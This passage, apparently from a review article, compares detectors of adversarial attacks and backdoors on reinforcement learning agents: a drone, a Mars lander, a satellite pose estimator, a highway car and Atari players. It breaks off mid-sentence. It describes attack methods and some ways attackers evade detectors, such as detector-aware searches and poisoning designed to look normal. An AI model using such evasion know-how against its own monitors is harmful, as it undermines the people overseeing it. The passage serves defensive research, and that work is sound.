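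A single altered observation did little harm because the drone recovered. The attacks in the main test therefore lasted five time steps, starting at random moments. Under these attacks, the drone completed the course on 35 percent of its flights.

The abstract contrasts this figure with 97 percent for flights without an attack. This comparison exaggerates the damage because the drone had an additional safety system on those flights. The system, called an artificial potential field, is separate code that adds a turn away from any obstacle within a few metres and draws the drone towards the goal. The researchers entered the positions of the obstacles by hand, so the code did not depend on the depth image. They switched it off for the attacked flights to represent an agent that can't identify obstacles under attack.

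Without the safety field, the drone completed 80 percent of its flights even when nobody attacked it. The attack therefore accounts for the fall from 80 to 35 percent, and the missing safety field accounts for the rest of the drop. The 56 percent reduction in the paper's conclusion matches this comparison, since 45 is 56 percent of 80. The comparison may not be exact, because the results list the 80 percent under an agent that had also trained without the field. A loss of 45 percentage points would still make the drone useless for most purposes.

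### Three detectors for one drone

The researchers first tried a simple fully connected network, the type of detector that had worked for Fidel and colleagues. It was right 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But this did not quite test the earlier method. The SHAP calculations took about 13 seconds per time step, which suggests that the network used the importance of individual pixels, while Fidel and colleagues had used a hidden layer.

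Their next detector treated the SHAP values of the pixels as a picture. In normal flight, the largest values lie along the edges of obstacles, so the picture shows clean outlines. Under attack, importance should shift from the edges to the pixels the attacker altered. A convolutional network took the pictures from the last five time steps as input. It reached 99 percent accuracy on its training data and 90 percent on held-out data, but only 80 percent on the test course, probably because it had learned patterns specific to the training flights.

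The third detector uses far fewer SHAP values. One layer of the policy condenses the recent depth images into 48 values, which the network then combines with the bearing and distance to the goal. Hickling and colleagues split the policy at this point and calculated SHAP values for the 48 intermediate values instead of the 163,840 pixel values. A single set of 48 provides little information, so the detector takes the sets from ten consecutive time steps. It is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. The researchers trained it on 15,000 normal and 15,000 attacked samples, and it reached 91 percent accuracy. Unlike the image-based detector, it did about as well on the test course as on held-back training data.

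The table shows the accuracy of each detector and the computing time per decision.

| Detector | Accuracy | Choosing the action | Calculating SHAP values | Judging them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 56% | 0.053 s | 13.14 s | 0.056 s |
| Image-based | 80% | 0.052 s | 13.33 s | 0.162 s |
| Recurrent | 91% | 0.056 s | 0.019 s | 0.001 s |

The recurrent detector adds 0.02 seconds to each decision. The image-based detector takes more than 13 seconds, so it could produce only one or two results during the flight.

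Hickling and colleagues suspected that the image-based detector could not exceed 80 percent accuracy because many attacks hardly changed the drone's action, leaving nothing to detect. The attack success rate is consistent with this explanation. Half of the test observations were attacked, so a detector that flagged the 61.1 percent of attacks that succeeded and nothing else would have an accuracy of (61.1 + 100) / 2, or about 80.6 percent.

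The recurrent detector exceeds this supposed limit. With 91 percent accuracy on such a test, it missed at most 18 percent of the attacks. If no more than 61.1 percent of the attacks succeeded, it must also have caught some that barely changed the drone's command, and these make up at least a fifth of all attacks. The sum rule can't explain these detections, because it guarantees a change in the SHAP values only when the output changes. Importance values inside the network can apparently be used to detect some attacks that can't be detected from the action.

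It's harder to say why the recurrent detector did better, because it differed from the image-based one in the layer it monitored, the number of time steps, the amount of training data and the type of network, and the researchers did not vary these one at a time. They also trained and tested it on the same kind of attack, so their result does not show whether it could detect a method it was not trained on, as Fidel and colleagues' detector did.

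### Landing on Mars

The same group at City, University of London ran a second test on reinforcement learning agents. In *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC*, Wang and Aouf (2024) simulated a spacecraft descending into Jezero Crater on Mars (GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control). The observation is the current and previous camera images of the ground, each only 24 by 24 pixels, and the action is the thrust in three directions. Because the view changes so much during the descent, the researchers trained three agents with SAC. One flies the lander above 400 metres, another takes over down to 30 metres, and the third completes the landing.

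Without an attack, all 300 test landings succeeded, meaning the lander touched down within 5 metres of the target at less than 2 metres per second.

As on the drone, the detector monitors a narrow point inside the policy, in this case the 16 values into which the lander's network condenses the two images. Each of these has one SHAP value for each of the three directions of thrust, 48 in total. The detector is again an LSTM, but it processes the three directions in sequence instead of ten time steps. It therefore classifies each moment separately, and its success suggests that a detector does not always need to track importance values over time.

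Wang and Aouf trained the detector on 30,000 normal examples and 30,000 attacked with FGSM at five strengths. It classified 97.16 percent of held-out examples correctly. They then ran it during 30 landings at each strength. In each landing, the attack began at a random moment and continued for 30 time steps or until the lander touched the ground.

| ε | Successful landings | Detector's accuracy |
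|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 100% | 84.0% |
| 5/255 | 40% | 98.94% |
| 10/255 | 20% | 99.39% |
| 15/255 | 3.33% | 99.76% |
| 20/255 | 0% | 99.64% |
| Average given in the paper | 48.67% | 96.35% |
| Average of the rows | 32.67% | 96.35% |

Either the average landing rate in the paper or one of the five rows is wrong. The rows correspond to 49 successful landings out of 150, or 32.67 percent. The average accuracy is correct.

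The results in the table are some of the best evidence for importance-based detection. The only attack that was hard to detect was too weak to spoil a single landing, while the attacks that caused crashes or missed targets were easy to detect. If this held generally, an attacker could not do damage without being detected.

However, Wang and Aouf tested no attacks between 1/255, where every landing succeeded, and 5/255, where 18 of the 30 failed. An attack of 2/255 or 3/255 might make some landings fail and still escape the detector fairly often.

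The detector may also have missed most of the attacked time steps at 1/255, the weakest attack, despite its 84 percent accuracy. If the attack covered a fifth of the time steps in each landing, a detector that caught only a fifth of the attacked steps and raised no false alarms would reach 84 percent. The results for the stronger attacks don't have this weakness, because under the same assumption an accuracy of 99 percent means that the detector missed at most 5 percent of the attacked steps.

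As in the drone study, the detector was trained on the same attack it was tested on, here even at the same five strengths. FGSM is also the simplest gradient attack. The lander results don't show whether the detector would catch PGD, learned attackers or the smoothed perturbations that change little from one frame to the next.

### Unfamiliar states

The European Space Agency (ESA) funded the lander project. Its summary of the project, *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), adds a harder test and a second detector, based on a transformer. In the easier test, the attack began at a random moment and continued until touchdown. In the harder test, it began within the first 130 time steps and lasted 30 steps. By the time it stopped, the attack had often pushed the lander into situations that did not occur in the training data. The camera images were genuine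 again, but they were unlike anything the detector had been trained to classify as normal.

| Detector | Attack until touchdown | Attack stops after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 96.06% | 90.16% |
| Transformer | 97.89% | 92.92% |

The LSTM's share of wrong judgements rose from 3.9 to 9.8 percent, and the transformer's from 2.1 to 7.1 percent. The toy drone example shows why we would expect this increase. An unusual observation has unusual importance values even when no one has tampered with it, so the detector cannot determine from the values alone whether an attacker or the terrain is responsible.

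The result conflicts with the 96.35 percent that Wang and Aouf report, since they also describe attacks of 30 steps. The timing of the attacks may explain the difference. If an attack can begin at any moment of the descent, many attacks last until touchdown, so the detector rarely has to classify steps after an attack has ended.

Unfamiliar states matter beyond this test because an agent can reach them without any attack, for example when it meets a gust of wind or terrain missing from the simulator. The drop in accuracy is therefore relevant to false alarms as well as missed attacks, although ESA does not separate the two kinds of error.

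### From digital to projected attacks

The same project tested the method on real photographs, though not with a reinforcement learning agent. In *Robust adversarial attacks detection for deep learning based relative pose estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2025) attack a pose estimator, a convolutional network that works out a satellite's position and orientation from camera images so that another spacecraft can approach it. Their detector reads one SHAP value for each pairing of 1,000 neurons in the estimator with its nine outputs, 9,000 values in total. They report an average accuracy of 99.21 percent on computer-generated images with FGSM attacks.

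For the real images, the researchers built a one-ninth scale model of the Jason-1 satellite and used a robot arm to move a camera towards it. They trained the estimator and the detector on computer-generated images of the model, then added FGSM perturbations to the photographs. The detector's average accuracy was 96.29 percent, which is respectable because the photographs contained noise and lighting that were absent from the training images.

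Both averages cover only the three weakest of the five attack strengths tested, so they are lower than the full results justify. Over all five, they would be about 99.5 and 97.8 percent. On the photographs, the detector made no mistakes when ε was 0.1 or more, but its accuracy fell to 90.44 percent at 0.01.

Wang and colleagues simulated a spacecraft's approach to a satellite from 60 metres to 10 metres and attacked for 5 to 20 frames at various distances. The weakest attack, with an ε of 0.01, was again harmless in these simulations, as the spacecraft always reached its target. With an ε of 0.05, it missed when the attack lasted 15 frames or more and began within 30 metres of the satellite. The detector was almost perfectly accurate at this strength on the computer-generated images.

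All of these attacks altered the image after the camera had taken it. According to ESA, the team also used a projector to shine the calculated pattern onto the model satellite, so that the perturbation passed through a real camera. The detector's average accuracy then fell to 80 percent. The summary suggests causes including the lighting, the resizing of the image and the camera's own processing.

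A detector trained on digital perturbations may therefore fail to protect a robot against physical attacks, because it may learn details that do not survive projection, printing or a change of viewing angle. But these changes also weaken the attack, and the summary does not report how much the projected patterns misled the pose estimator. If the patterns that escaped detection had little effect, the 80 percent figure would be less worrying than it looks.

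The drone and spacecraft studies (Hickling and colleagues; Wang and Aouf) leave the question of what the machine should do after an alarm to future research.

### Explanation drift in network traffic

The drone, lander and satellite studies all come from one research group, so work by other groups is valuable even when it concerns different systems. Researchers have taken particular interest in intrusion detection, where a program looks for hostile traffic on a computer network. *Robust Intrusion Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a method that uses explanations to detect adversarial inputs and responds to them without a human operator, and evaluates it in real time.

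In *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) trained two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a simpler design called a GRU, to classify traffic as normal or as one of nine types of attack. Both were about 96 percent accurate. FGSM with an ε of 0.1 lowered accuracy to 61 percent for the LSTM and 51 percent for the GRU.

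The researchers then measured explanation drift, the average change in the SHAP values between a clean sample x and its attacked copy x′:

drift = ( |φ₁(x) − φ₁(x′)| + … + |φₙ(x) − φₙ(x′)| ) / n.

For the attack on the toy drone, the drift is (0.08 + 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.06) / 4 = 0.05. A second measure was the overlap between the most important inputs before and after the attack. A simple rule flagged a sample if the drift was high or the overlap was low. The researchers also trained a small detector on six such statistics.

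| Test | AUC for the LSTM | AUC for the GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, 100 samples | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Trained detector, 100 samples | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Simple rule, 2,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The larger test used a faster approximation of SHAP values and had clearly more modest results. Maseno and colleagues treat the smaller test as exploratory. They describe explanation drift as a useful additional signal that can't replace other monitoring.

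Even this may be generous, because calculating drift requires the clean sample, and a detector in operation receives only the attacked version. If it also had the clean sample, it could find every attack by comparing the two directly, without importance values. A useful detector would have to measure drift from some typical pattern instead, which is harder.

The AUC figures measure how well drift separates successful attacks from failed ones, not how well it separates attacks from normal traffic. In the smaller test, Maseno and colleagues counted a sample as adversarial only if the attack had changed the network's prediction. The remaining samples had also been attacked, but without success. The larger test seems to follow the same scheme, since its results imply that 37 and 47 percent of the samples counted as adversarial, which match the attack's success rates on the two networks.

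Drift did not cleanly separate successful attacks from failed ones. Successful attacks clustered at moderate drift, while failed ones were spread over both lower and higher values. A failed attack can cause a lot of drift, as the toy drone example shows. If an attacker raised the first input by 0.1 and the second by 0.2, their SHAP values would change by 0.2 and −0.2. The score and the turn would stay the same, but the drift would be 0.1, twice the drift from the attack that reversed the turn.

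### Importance values or the data behind them

In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a network that identifies how a radio signal encodes its data. They attacked 330 signals with PGD at increasing strengths and added up the SHAP values at each of 128 points along the signal. As the attacks grew stronger, the values fell and more of them became negative.

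This result follows largely from the sum rule, so it supports the idea less directly than it appears to. The researchers used the SHAP values for the correct type of signal. An attack that makes the network less confident in the correct type lowers the network's output for that type, so the sum of that output's SHAP values has to fall too. A detector could not use this decline in the same way, because it doesn't know the correct type.

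Dong and colleagues used SHAP values only for repair, to decide which points of an attacked signal to discard. Their detector takes the signal itself as input. It correctly recognized about 97 percent of unattacked signals, and its accuracy against PGD approached 100 percent at medium and high attack strengths. It did worse against an attack that searches for the smallest effective change. Their task differs from flying a drone, but the results show that a detector can do well without importance values.

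A similar doubt applies to Fidel and colleagues' detector. Only one layer of weights lies between the neurons they monitored and the classifier's scores for the ten classes. Before the classifier turns these scores into probabilities, each is a weighted sum of the 64 neurons' outputs, like the toy drone's score. A neuron's SHAP value for such a score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its output and the baseline. The 640 numbers in the signature would then be rescaled copies of 64 outputs, and a detector could learn the rescaling. Fidel and colleagues list published results for detectors that use neuron outputs directly, and some of those results are much weaker than their own. But the results come from different attacks and measures of success, so they don't show whether SHAP values or neuron outputs are the better input.

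On the drone and the lander, several layers lie between the monitored point and the action, so the SHAP values there are more than rescaled copies of the intermediate values. They reflect how the rest of the policy uses those values at that moment, including the effect of the drone's bearing to the goal. This may well help a detector. A straightforward test would be to train the recurrent detector once on the 48 SHAP values and once on the 48 intermediate values they come from, using the same flights and attacks. Neither Hickling and colleagues nor Wang and Aouf report such a comparison, so their results show that importance values can reveal an attack, but not that detection requires them.

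## The case for watching other signals

Many detectors don't use importance values. Some compare the agent's actions with its usual ones, and others measure how its network responds to an observation. Unlike the drone and lander detectors, most of these learn only from normal behaviour, so the defender doesn't have to guess which attack will come. Several also add almost nothing to the agent's computing time.

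### Predicting the next frame

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a second network to predict the next frame of an Atari game from the preceding frames and the agent's actions. At each step, the policy runs on both the received frame and the predicted one. Without an attack, both should give similar action probabilities. An attack changes the probabilities for the received frame but should hardly affect those for the predicted frame.

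The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a Pong agent can move up, stay or move down. It assigns these actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the predicted frame, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the received frame. The distance is 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 = 1.4, where the maximum is 2, and the detector flags the step if this distance exceeds its threshold.

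The prediction depends on earlier frames, which the attacker may also have altered. Lin and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the changes target the policy, not the predictor. In their tests, the distance still revealed attacks that lasted 200 frames.

The researchers tested DQN agents on five games and trained each predictor on a million frames. They attacked half of all steps with an ε of 0.003, using FGSM, BIM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes a network choose a different output. Frame prediction compared favourably with three detectors designed for image classifiers. But the researchers counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, which favours this detector because it can't detect attacks that leave the action probabilities almost unchanged.

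Unlike a plain alarm, frame prediction gives the agent a predicted frame to act on until the attack ends. The agents that acted on predicted frames kept a good score even when an attacker altered a large share of the real ones.

Tekgul and colleagues rebuilt the method for their own Pong agent. With frame prediction and an ε of 0.01, the agent regained its perfect score of 21 under FGSM but scored only about 0.7 and 0.4 under their two universal patterns. It lost 21 to 0 under a third fixed pattern, which they computed by averaging FGSM gradients over many frames.

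A possible reason is that a fixed pattern also appears in all the earlier frames, so a predictor that copies the background may copy the pattern too. Lin and colleagues had considered a similar attack but knew of no frame predictor that could reproduce a perturbation aimed at another network.

The method also needs a predictable environment. Lin and colleagues' detector performed worse with less accurate predictors, and they expect difficulties outside controlled settings. A street, for example, is much harder to predict than Pong. Even in the simple game Freeway, with no attack under way, Tekgul and colleagues' agent scored 32 with the defence and 34 without it, probably because of false alarms.

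### The order of the agent's actions

Tekgul and colleagues' own detector ignores the observations and watches only the actions. In normal play, the chance that an agent follows one action with another is much the same from episode to episode, and an attack disturbs this pattern. The detector counts the pairs of successive actions and compares their probabilities with the normal ones, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

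divergence = Σ p · log(p / q),

where p is the normal probability of an action and q its probability in the current episode. Suppose that after moving up, an agent normally moves up again 80 percent of the time and down 20 percent. If an attack makes the two equally likely, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4 = 0.19. If the pattern hasn't changed, it is zero.

The detector learns the normal probabilities from 12 episodes and sets its threshold with another 24. It needs no access to the policy's weights during the game, and updating a table of counts takes very little computing.

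Tekgul and colleagues tested the detector against five attacks on DQN, A2C and PPO agents, running ten episodes for each combination of attack and agent. In Pong, it caught every attack and raised no false alarms. In Freeway, its results were perfect in 12 of 15 combinations, and in the worst combination it missed half of the attacked episodes. The attacks it missed there changed few of the agent's actions, and at least one left the score high, so some of these misses did little harm.

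The detector performed worst in Breakout. Against one fixed pattern on the DQN agent, it caught only a fifth of the attacked episodes, and only a fifth of its alarms were correct. The detector skips the first 60 steps of an episode because it has counted too few actions by then for the divergence to be reliable, and an attacked game of Breakout can end after 112 steps.

In Pong, the method skips the first 400 steps. Hickling and colleagues' drone takes about 0.076 seconds per decision with its detector running, so 400 steps would take about 30 seconds, and a drone could crash long before the first possible alarm. The method also relies on a short list of actions, but a drone's rate of turn varies continuously and would have to be divided into ranges.

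The results also make the detector look somewhat better than it is. It learns only from normal episodes, but the researchers chose its settings for each game and agent by searching for the best scores against these same attacks. They acknowledge that an attacker could avoid detection by attacking less often, but would then do less damage.

In Pong, the agent suspended the game when the detector raised an alarm, so it never lost at an ε of 0.01 or 0.02, but a drone in flight cannot pause this way.

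### How the loss curves around an observation

*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* describes a detector that can judge a single step. In this work, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) use the attackers' usual loss, −log p for the policy's preferred action. The detector shifts the observation by a small amount η, along the sign of the loss gradient, and compares the new loss with the value that a straight line would predict:

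score = loss(x + η) − [ loss(x) + gradient · η ].

Suppose the loss is 0.30 and the gradient predicts 0.35 after the shift. If the new loss is only 0.31, the score is −0.04, so the loss curves downwards. If the new loss is 0.352, the score is 0.002, and the loss is almost straight. The detector records the average score and its standard deviation during a normal run. With an average of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the second score would lie 4.2 standard deviations from the average, and the detector would flag it.

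The score differs because the attacker creates an attacked observation by searching nearby observations for one at which the wrong action has a low loss. Where the loss curves steeply downwards, a small further step would lower it more, so the search tends to continue until the downward curve is mild. Normal observations don't come from such a search, since training adjusts the network's weights and not its inputs.

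Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen derive a bound from this. Suppose the attacker minimizes the loss of the wrong action plus a penalty for moving away from the true observation, and the penalty curves upwards by at most c. At a local minimum, the loss can't curve downwards by more than c, because otherwise the attacker could reduce the total by changing the observation slightly. The bound explains the method but doesn't guarantee detection, because real attacks don't always reach a local minimum.

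The researchers tested the detector on seven Atari games with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1 percent. Momentum attacks are versions of BIM that carry over part of the previous step, and the elastic net attack is a version of Carlini–Wagner that changes fewer pixels. DeepFool moves towards the nearest boundary between two actions. The table gives the detection rates, with averages of the seven results.

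| Attack | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.4% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Momentum | 91.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Nesterov momentum | 86.5% | 100% | 96.4% |
| DeepFool | 86.0% | 99.6% | 92.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 71.3% | 98.8% | 85.5% |
| Elastic net | 68.7% | 94.3% | 80.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, aware of the detector | 38.1% | 84.9% | 62.9% |

These are strong results for a detector that has never been shown an attack. A detector designed for image classifiers caught no more than 12 percent of the Carlini–Wagner attacks in any game. FGSM, the only attack used on the lander, was the easiest to catch.

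In the last row, the attacker also minimized the detector's score, using up to 30,000 search steps for each observation. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only versions of the attack that kept at least 90 percent of its effect on the agent. This test is very demanding, since an attacker could hardly run such a long search between two frames.

The experiments don't cover universal patterns, and the theory gives less reason to expect detection to work against them. A pattern that works on most observations doesn't come from a search around any single one, so the loss around an observation with the pattern added may curve much as it does around a normal observation.

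Each judgement takes one gradient calculation and two runs of the policy. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen designed the method for discrete actions with probabilities, so it would need changes to protect an actor that outputs a single rate of turn. They call it the first method for detecting adversarial manipulation in deep reinforcement learning, although Lin and colleagues had published a detection method six years earlier.

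### A highway driver with an emergency stop

The activations inside the policy network are another signal, and the agent computes them anyway. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues used them to protect a simulated car in *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. A PPO agent drives the car on a motorway. It observes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and chooses one of five actions: move to the left lane, move to the right lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. Its policy network has two layers of 256 neurons, and each episode lasts at most 40 steps.

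The researchers designed three attacks, each of which alters the sensor readings so that the agent takes actions the attacker has chosen:

- The braking attack makes the car slow down until it stands still in its lane, where other vehicles may hit it.
- The speeding attack makes it accelerate at every step.
- The lane-changing attack makes it swerve left and right in turn.

All three use PGD with 20 steps. Their ε limits the overall size of the change and ranges from 0 to 3.

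Pintor and colleagues trained the detectors only on normal episodes, recording the activations of both layers (512 numbers per step) at one random moment in each of 500 episodes. They then tested the detectors on 1,000 more normal samples and 1,000 from each attack.

They compared eleven standard methods for finding unusual data. The nearest-neighbour method, for example, measures how far the current activations are from the most similar ones in the normal recordings. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal recordings and flags whatever falls outside it. Principal component analysis checks whether the activations fit the main patterns of variation in normal driving. According to Wu and colleagues, Xiang and colleagues applied the same technique to robot path planning and reported high detection rates at various attack strengths.

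| Method | Braking | Lane changing | Speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight methods, including the three above | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Isolation forest | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Histograms | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The figures are AUCs for the strongest attack (ε = 3). They show that a detector can separate attacked from normal steps almost perfectly without importance values. The weakest method uses each neuron's activation separately, which suggests that part of the signal is in how the activations combine.

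The test may have been fairly easy, however. The attacker altered the readings throughout an episode, and the researchers sampled a random step from it. By then, a car that had braked or swerved for several seconds was probably in a situation that is rare in normal driving, so the detector may have recognized the consequences of the attack as well as the altered readings. The published AUCs also don't show how well the detectors would do against weaker attacks, which were the hardest to catch on the lander.

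Pintor and colleagues then gave the agent a sixth action, an emergency stop, which it takes when the detector's score is high enough. They used the one-class support vector machine with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Over 1,000 episodes per setting, the detector reduced the number of crashes the attacks caused.

That false-alarm rate is far too high for a real car. If false alarms occurred independently at each step, a normal 40-step drive would finish without one only 1.5 percent of the time (0.9⁴⁰). The simulation also exaggerates the benefit, because it ends the episode at the first alarm and assumes the car has stopped safely in the emergency lane. Under that rule, even a detector that raised alarms at random would prevent some crashes. The high AUCs suggest that a much lower false-alarm rate would still have caught most of the strong attacks, but the researchers don't report crash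 rates at such a rate.

### Triggers that fit the scene

Activations can also reveal backdoors. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) studied triggers that look like an ordinary part of the scene. In Breakout, where the player knocks tiles out of a wall, their trigger was a missing tile in a place where normal play never removes one. They tested an earlier defence that filters each observation, keeping only the kinds of variation found in normal games. The filter removed a white square in the corner of the screen but left the missing tile, because missing tiles are normal in Breakout. It also took days to prepare, longer than training the agent.

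For their own detector, they used a grid world in which a PPO agent has to cross a river of lava. The trigger was a set of extra lava squares that formed a cross with the river. When the cross appeared, the backdoored agent walked into the lava. Without it, the agent succeeded about 95 percent of the time, as did an agent with no backdoor.

Vyas and colleagues built a simple detector from activations recorded during 10,000 episodes without the trigger. They noted each neuron's usual range, for example the middle 96 percent of its values. During a new episode, the detector counts the activations outside these ranges and flags the episode if the count is too high. The best version caught 92 percent of episodes with a trigger and flagged 3 percent of normal ones.

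This supports the idea that an ordinary-looking scene can still produce unusual activity inside the network. But 92 percent is the best result from 720 combinations of nine sets of ranges and 80 thresholds, and the defender would have to choose among them without examples of the trigger. The detector also classifies whole episodes, so in this grid world the agent could already be in the lava by the time the detector flags a problem.

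### Unusual behaviour as a sign of a backdoor

Two detectors from 2026 look for backdoors from outside the network. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, use the agent's action probabilities. For each action k, they measure the average probability μ and its standard deviation σ in clean runs, then calculate a drift score at every step:

drift = ½ Σ [ (pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ ]².

Suppose two actions have average probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a step where the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, each is three standard deviations from its average, so the drift is ½ × (9 + 9) = 9. The detector combines the average drift over a run with the share of steps whose drift is rare in clean runs. About one clean run in 20 exceeds the detector's threshold.

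Yu and colleagues report that a backdoor shifts these probabilities slightly even when the trigger is absent, because the network had to learn two conflicting tasks. If that holds generally, a defender could spot an infected agent before anyone used the trigger. The defender would then need to get the clean statistics from an agent they already trust, and someone who has just downloaded a policy may not have one.

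When the drift stays high for several steps, the defence can replace the agent's action with the most common action at the same point in earlier clean runs. This might work in a game that unfolds similarly every time, but a drone using this defence would repeat an old manoeuvre regardless of the obstacles ahead.

The detector in *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) requires only the agent's observations and actions. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction, fitted to 20,000 clean episodes. The variance grows as a case becomes less like the training examples, and the detector flags steps where it is high. In the simplest Gaussian process, with a single noise-free example at distance d, the variance is 1 − exp(−d²), which is about 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

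The model needs a complete episode, but a detector in operation has only the episode so far. The detector therefore joins this to the endings of recorded episodes, calculates the variance for each combination and averages the middle half of the results. Accuracy levelled off at around 64 recorded endings, so each judgement requires dozens of runs of the model.

Guo and Huang also tried to evade their own detector by making the triggered actions resemble normal ones. The agent then learned the backdoor only when they poisoned more than 40 percent of the training data. Above that level, the agent played noticeably worse without the trigger, and the variance rose well above normal when the trigger appeared. This is one of the few attacks on these detectors that takes the defence into account, but they tested it on only two games.

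### Comparing the detectors

The table compares what each detector needs, how much work it adds and how the researchers scored it. A dash means the scoring rule is unclear.

| Detector | What it needs | Added work per step | What it judges | Unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance values (Hickling and colleagues) | Weights; 15,000 normal and 15,000 attacked samples | 0.02 seconds | Each step | Counted |
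| Frame prediction (Lin and colleagues) | Action probabilities; a million frames per game | One prediction and an extra policy run | Each step | Not counted |
| Order of actions (Tekgul and colleagues) | Actions; 36 normal episodes | An update to a table | The episode so far | Counted |
| Curvature of the loss (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen) | Weights; a normal run | One gradient and two policy runs | Each step | – |
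| Activations of the driver (Pintor and colleagues) | Activations; 500 normal samples | One check for unusual data | Each step | Counted |
| Activations in the lava world (Vyas and colleagues) | Activations; 10,000 normal episodes | A count | Whole episodes | Counted |
| Gaussian process (Guo and Huang) | Observations and actions; 20,000 normal episodes | Dozens of model runs | Each step | – |

Of the detectors that judge single steps, the activation detector of Pintor and colleagues looks best in theory. It needs few examples, none of them attacked, and it reuses numbers the policy has already calculated. The importance-based detector takes longer because it must first calculate SHAP values, although 0.02 seconds is still fast enough for the drone.

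Hickling and colleagues could have avoided the need for attacked examples by training a one-class support vector machine on the same SHAP values from normal flights alone. The highway result makes this worth trying, but it equally suggests that the 48 intermediate values might be enough without the SHAP calculation.

The published scores are hard to compare because studies treat unsuccessful attacks differently. The drone's detector was scored on all attacks, successful or not, and missed at most 18 percent of them. Lin and colleagues counted only successful attacks in their detection rate. Under that rule, the drone's detector would have a perfect rate if all the attacks it missed were unsuccessful, but a rate of only about 70 percent if they were all among the 61.1 percent that succeeded.

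A fair comparison would test the detectors on the same agent under the same attacks. No published study appears to do this for a detector based on SHAP values. The closest is Guo and Huang's comparison of PolicyGuard with SHINE, an explanation-based backdoor defence from 2024.

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) finds a trigger in two stages. It first fits a model that predicts an episode's final reward and uses it to identify the steps that contributed most to a failure. It then looks for a mask that hides as much of the observation as possible at those steps without changing the agent's action. Whatever stays visible must be driving the action, so it probably contains the trigger. The method measures input importance without calculating Shapley values.

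Guo and Huang ran both methods on three Atari games, where the trigger was a patch, and four two-player robot games, where the trigger was an opponent's movements. In a second version of each attack, the attacker added a separate failing policy and a line of code that switches to it, instead of training the backdoor into the policy. STRIP, a defence for image classifiers, also requires the policy's action probabilities. The table gives the average AUCs.

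| Backdoor | Games | SHINE | PolicyGuard | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained into the policy | Atari | 0.819 | 0.856 | 0.900 |
| Trained into the policy | Robots | 0.796 | 0.859 | – |
| Separate code | Atari | 0.826 | 0.868 | 0.482 |
| Separate code | Robots | 0.810 | 0.878 | – |

PolicyGuard beat SHINE, the explanation-based method, in all four rows and was about 9 percent faster. It can also evaluate a step as it happens, whereas SHINE needs the complete episode. STRIP did best against ordinary patch triggers but did no better than guessing when the backdoor was separate code.

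PolicyGuard's margin over SHINE is modest, between 0.04 and 0.07, and Guo and Huang had to adapt SHINE themselves because it is designed to find a trigger and retrain the agent, not to judge individual steps. SHINE also works without a clean environment, while PolicyGuard needs thousands of clean episodes. The result is evidence against SHINE's way of using explanations to detect backdoors, but it provides little evidence about whether SHAP values would be worse than activations at detecting a gradient attack on a drone.

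*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) provides a shared test bed for detectors. It tests eight of them on a single DQN agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, with nine kinds of disturbance. It compares each score with normal scores from the same time step, so that a detector gets no credit for scores that rise during every landing. Several detectors recognized disturbed observations accurately, but most had trouble with delayed observations and with changes in how the craft responded to its controls. The disturbances represent faults and changing conditions, not deliberate attacks, and none of the eight detectors uses input importance. The software accepts new detectors and disturbances, so researchers could add a gradient attack and a SHAP-based detector, then compare that detector with the other eight on the same landings.

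## The case for agents that keep working under attack

After a detector raises an alarm, some program still has to choose the drone's next action, and the only one on board that can do so may be the policy under attack. An emergency stop suits a car better than a quadcopter in mid-air, and acting on predicted frames works only where the scene is predictable. Hickling and colleagues, who built the drone's detector, and Wang and Aouf, who built the lander's, left recovery to future work. Many researchers therefore try to make the policy itself withstand attacks, so that a missed attack does less harm.

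### Penalising changes of action

Attacking an agent while it learns is the obvious way to make it robust, but this often fails. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of all training steps in 2020, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper scored only 174 when tested without any attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that errors add up over an episode, so strong attacks can make the task impossible and leave the agent nothing to learn from, while weak attacks don't make it robust.

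Zhang and colleagues instead left the training episodes alone and added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty.

The penalty measures how far an attacker could move the agent's action. A PPO actor with one continuous action outputs an average action μ and samples around it with standard deviation σ. Its penalty is

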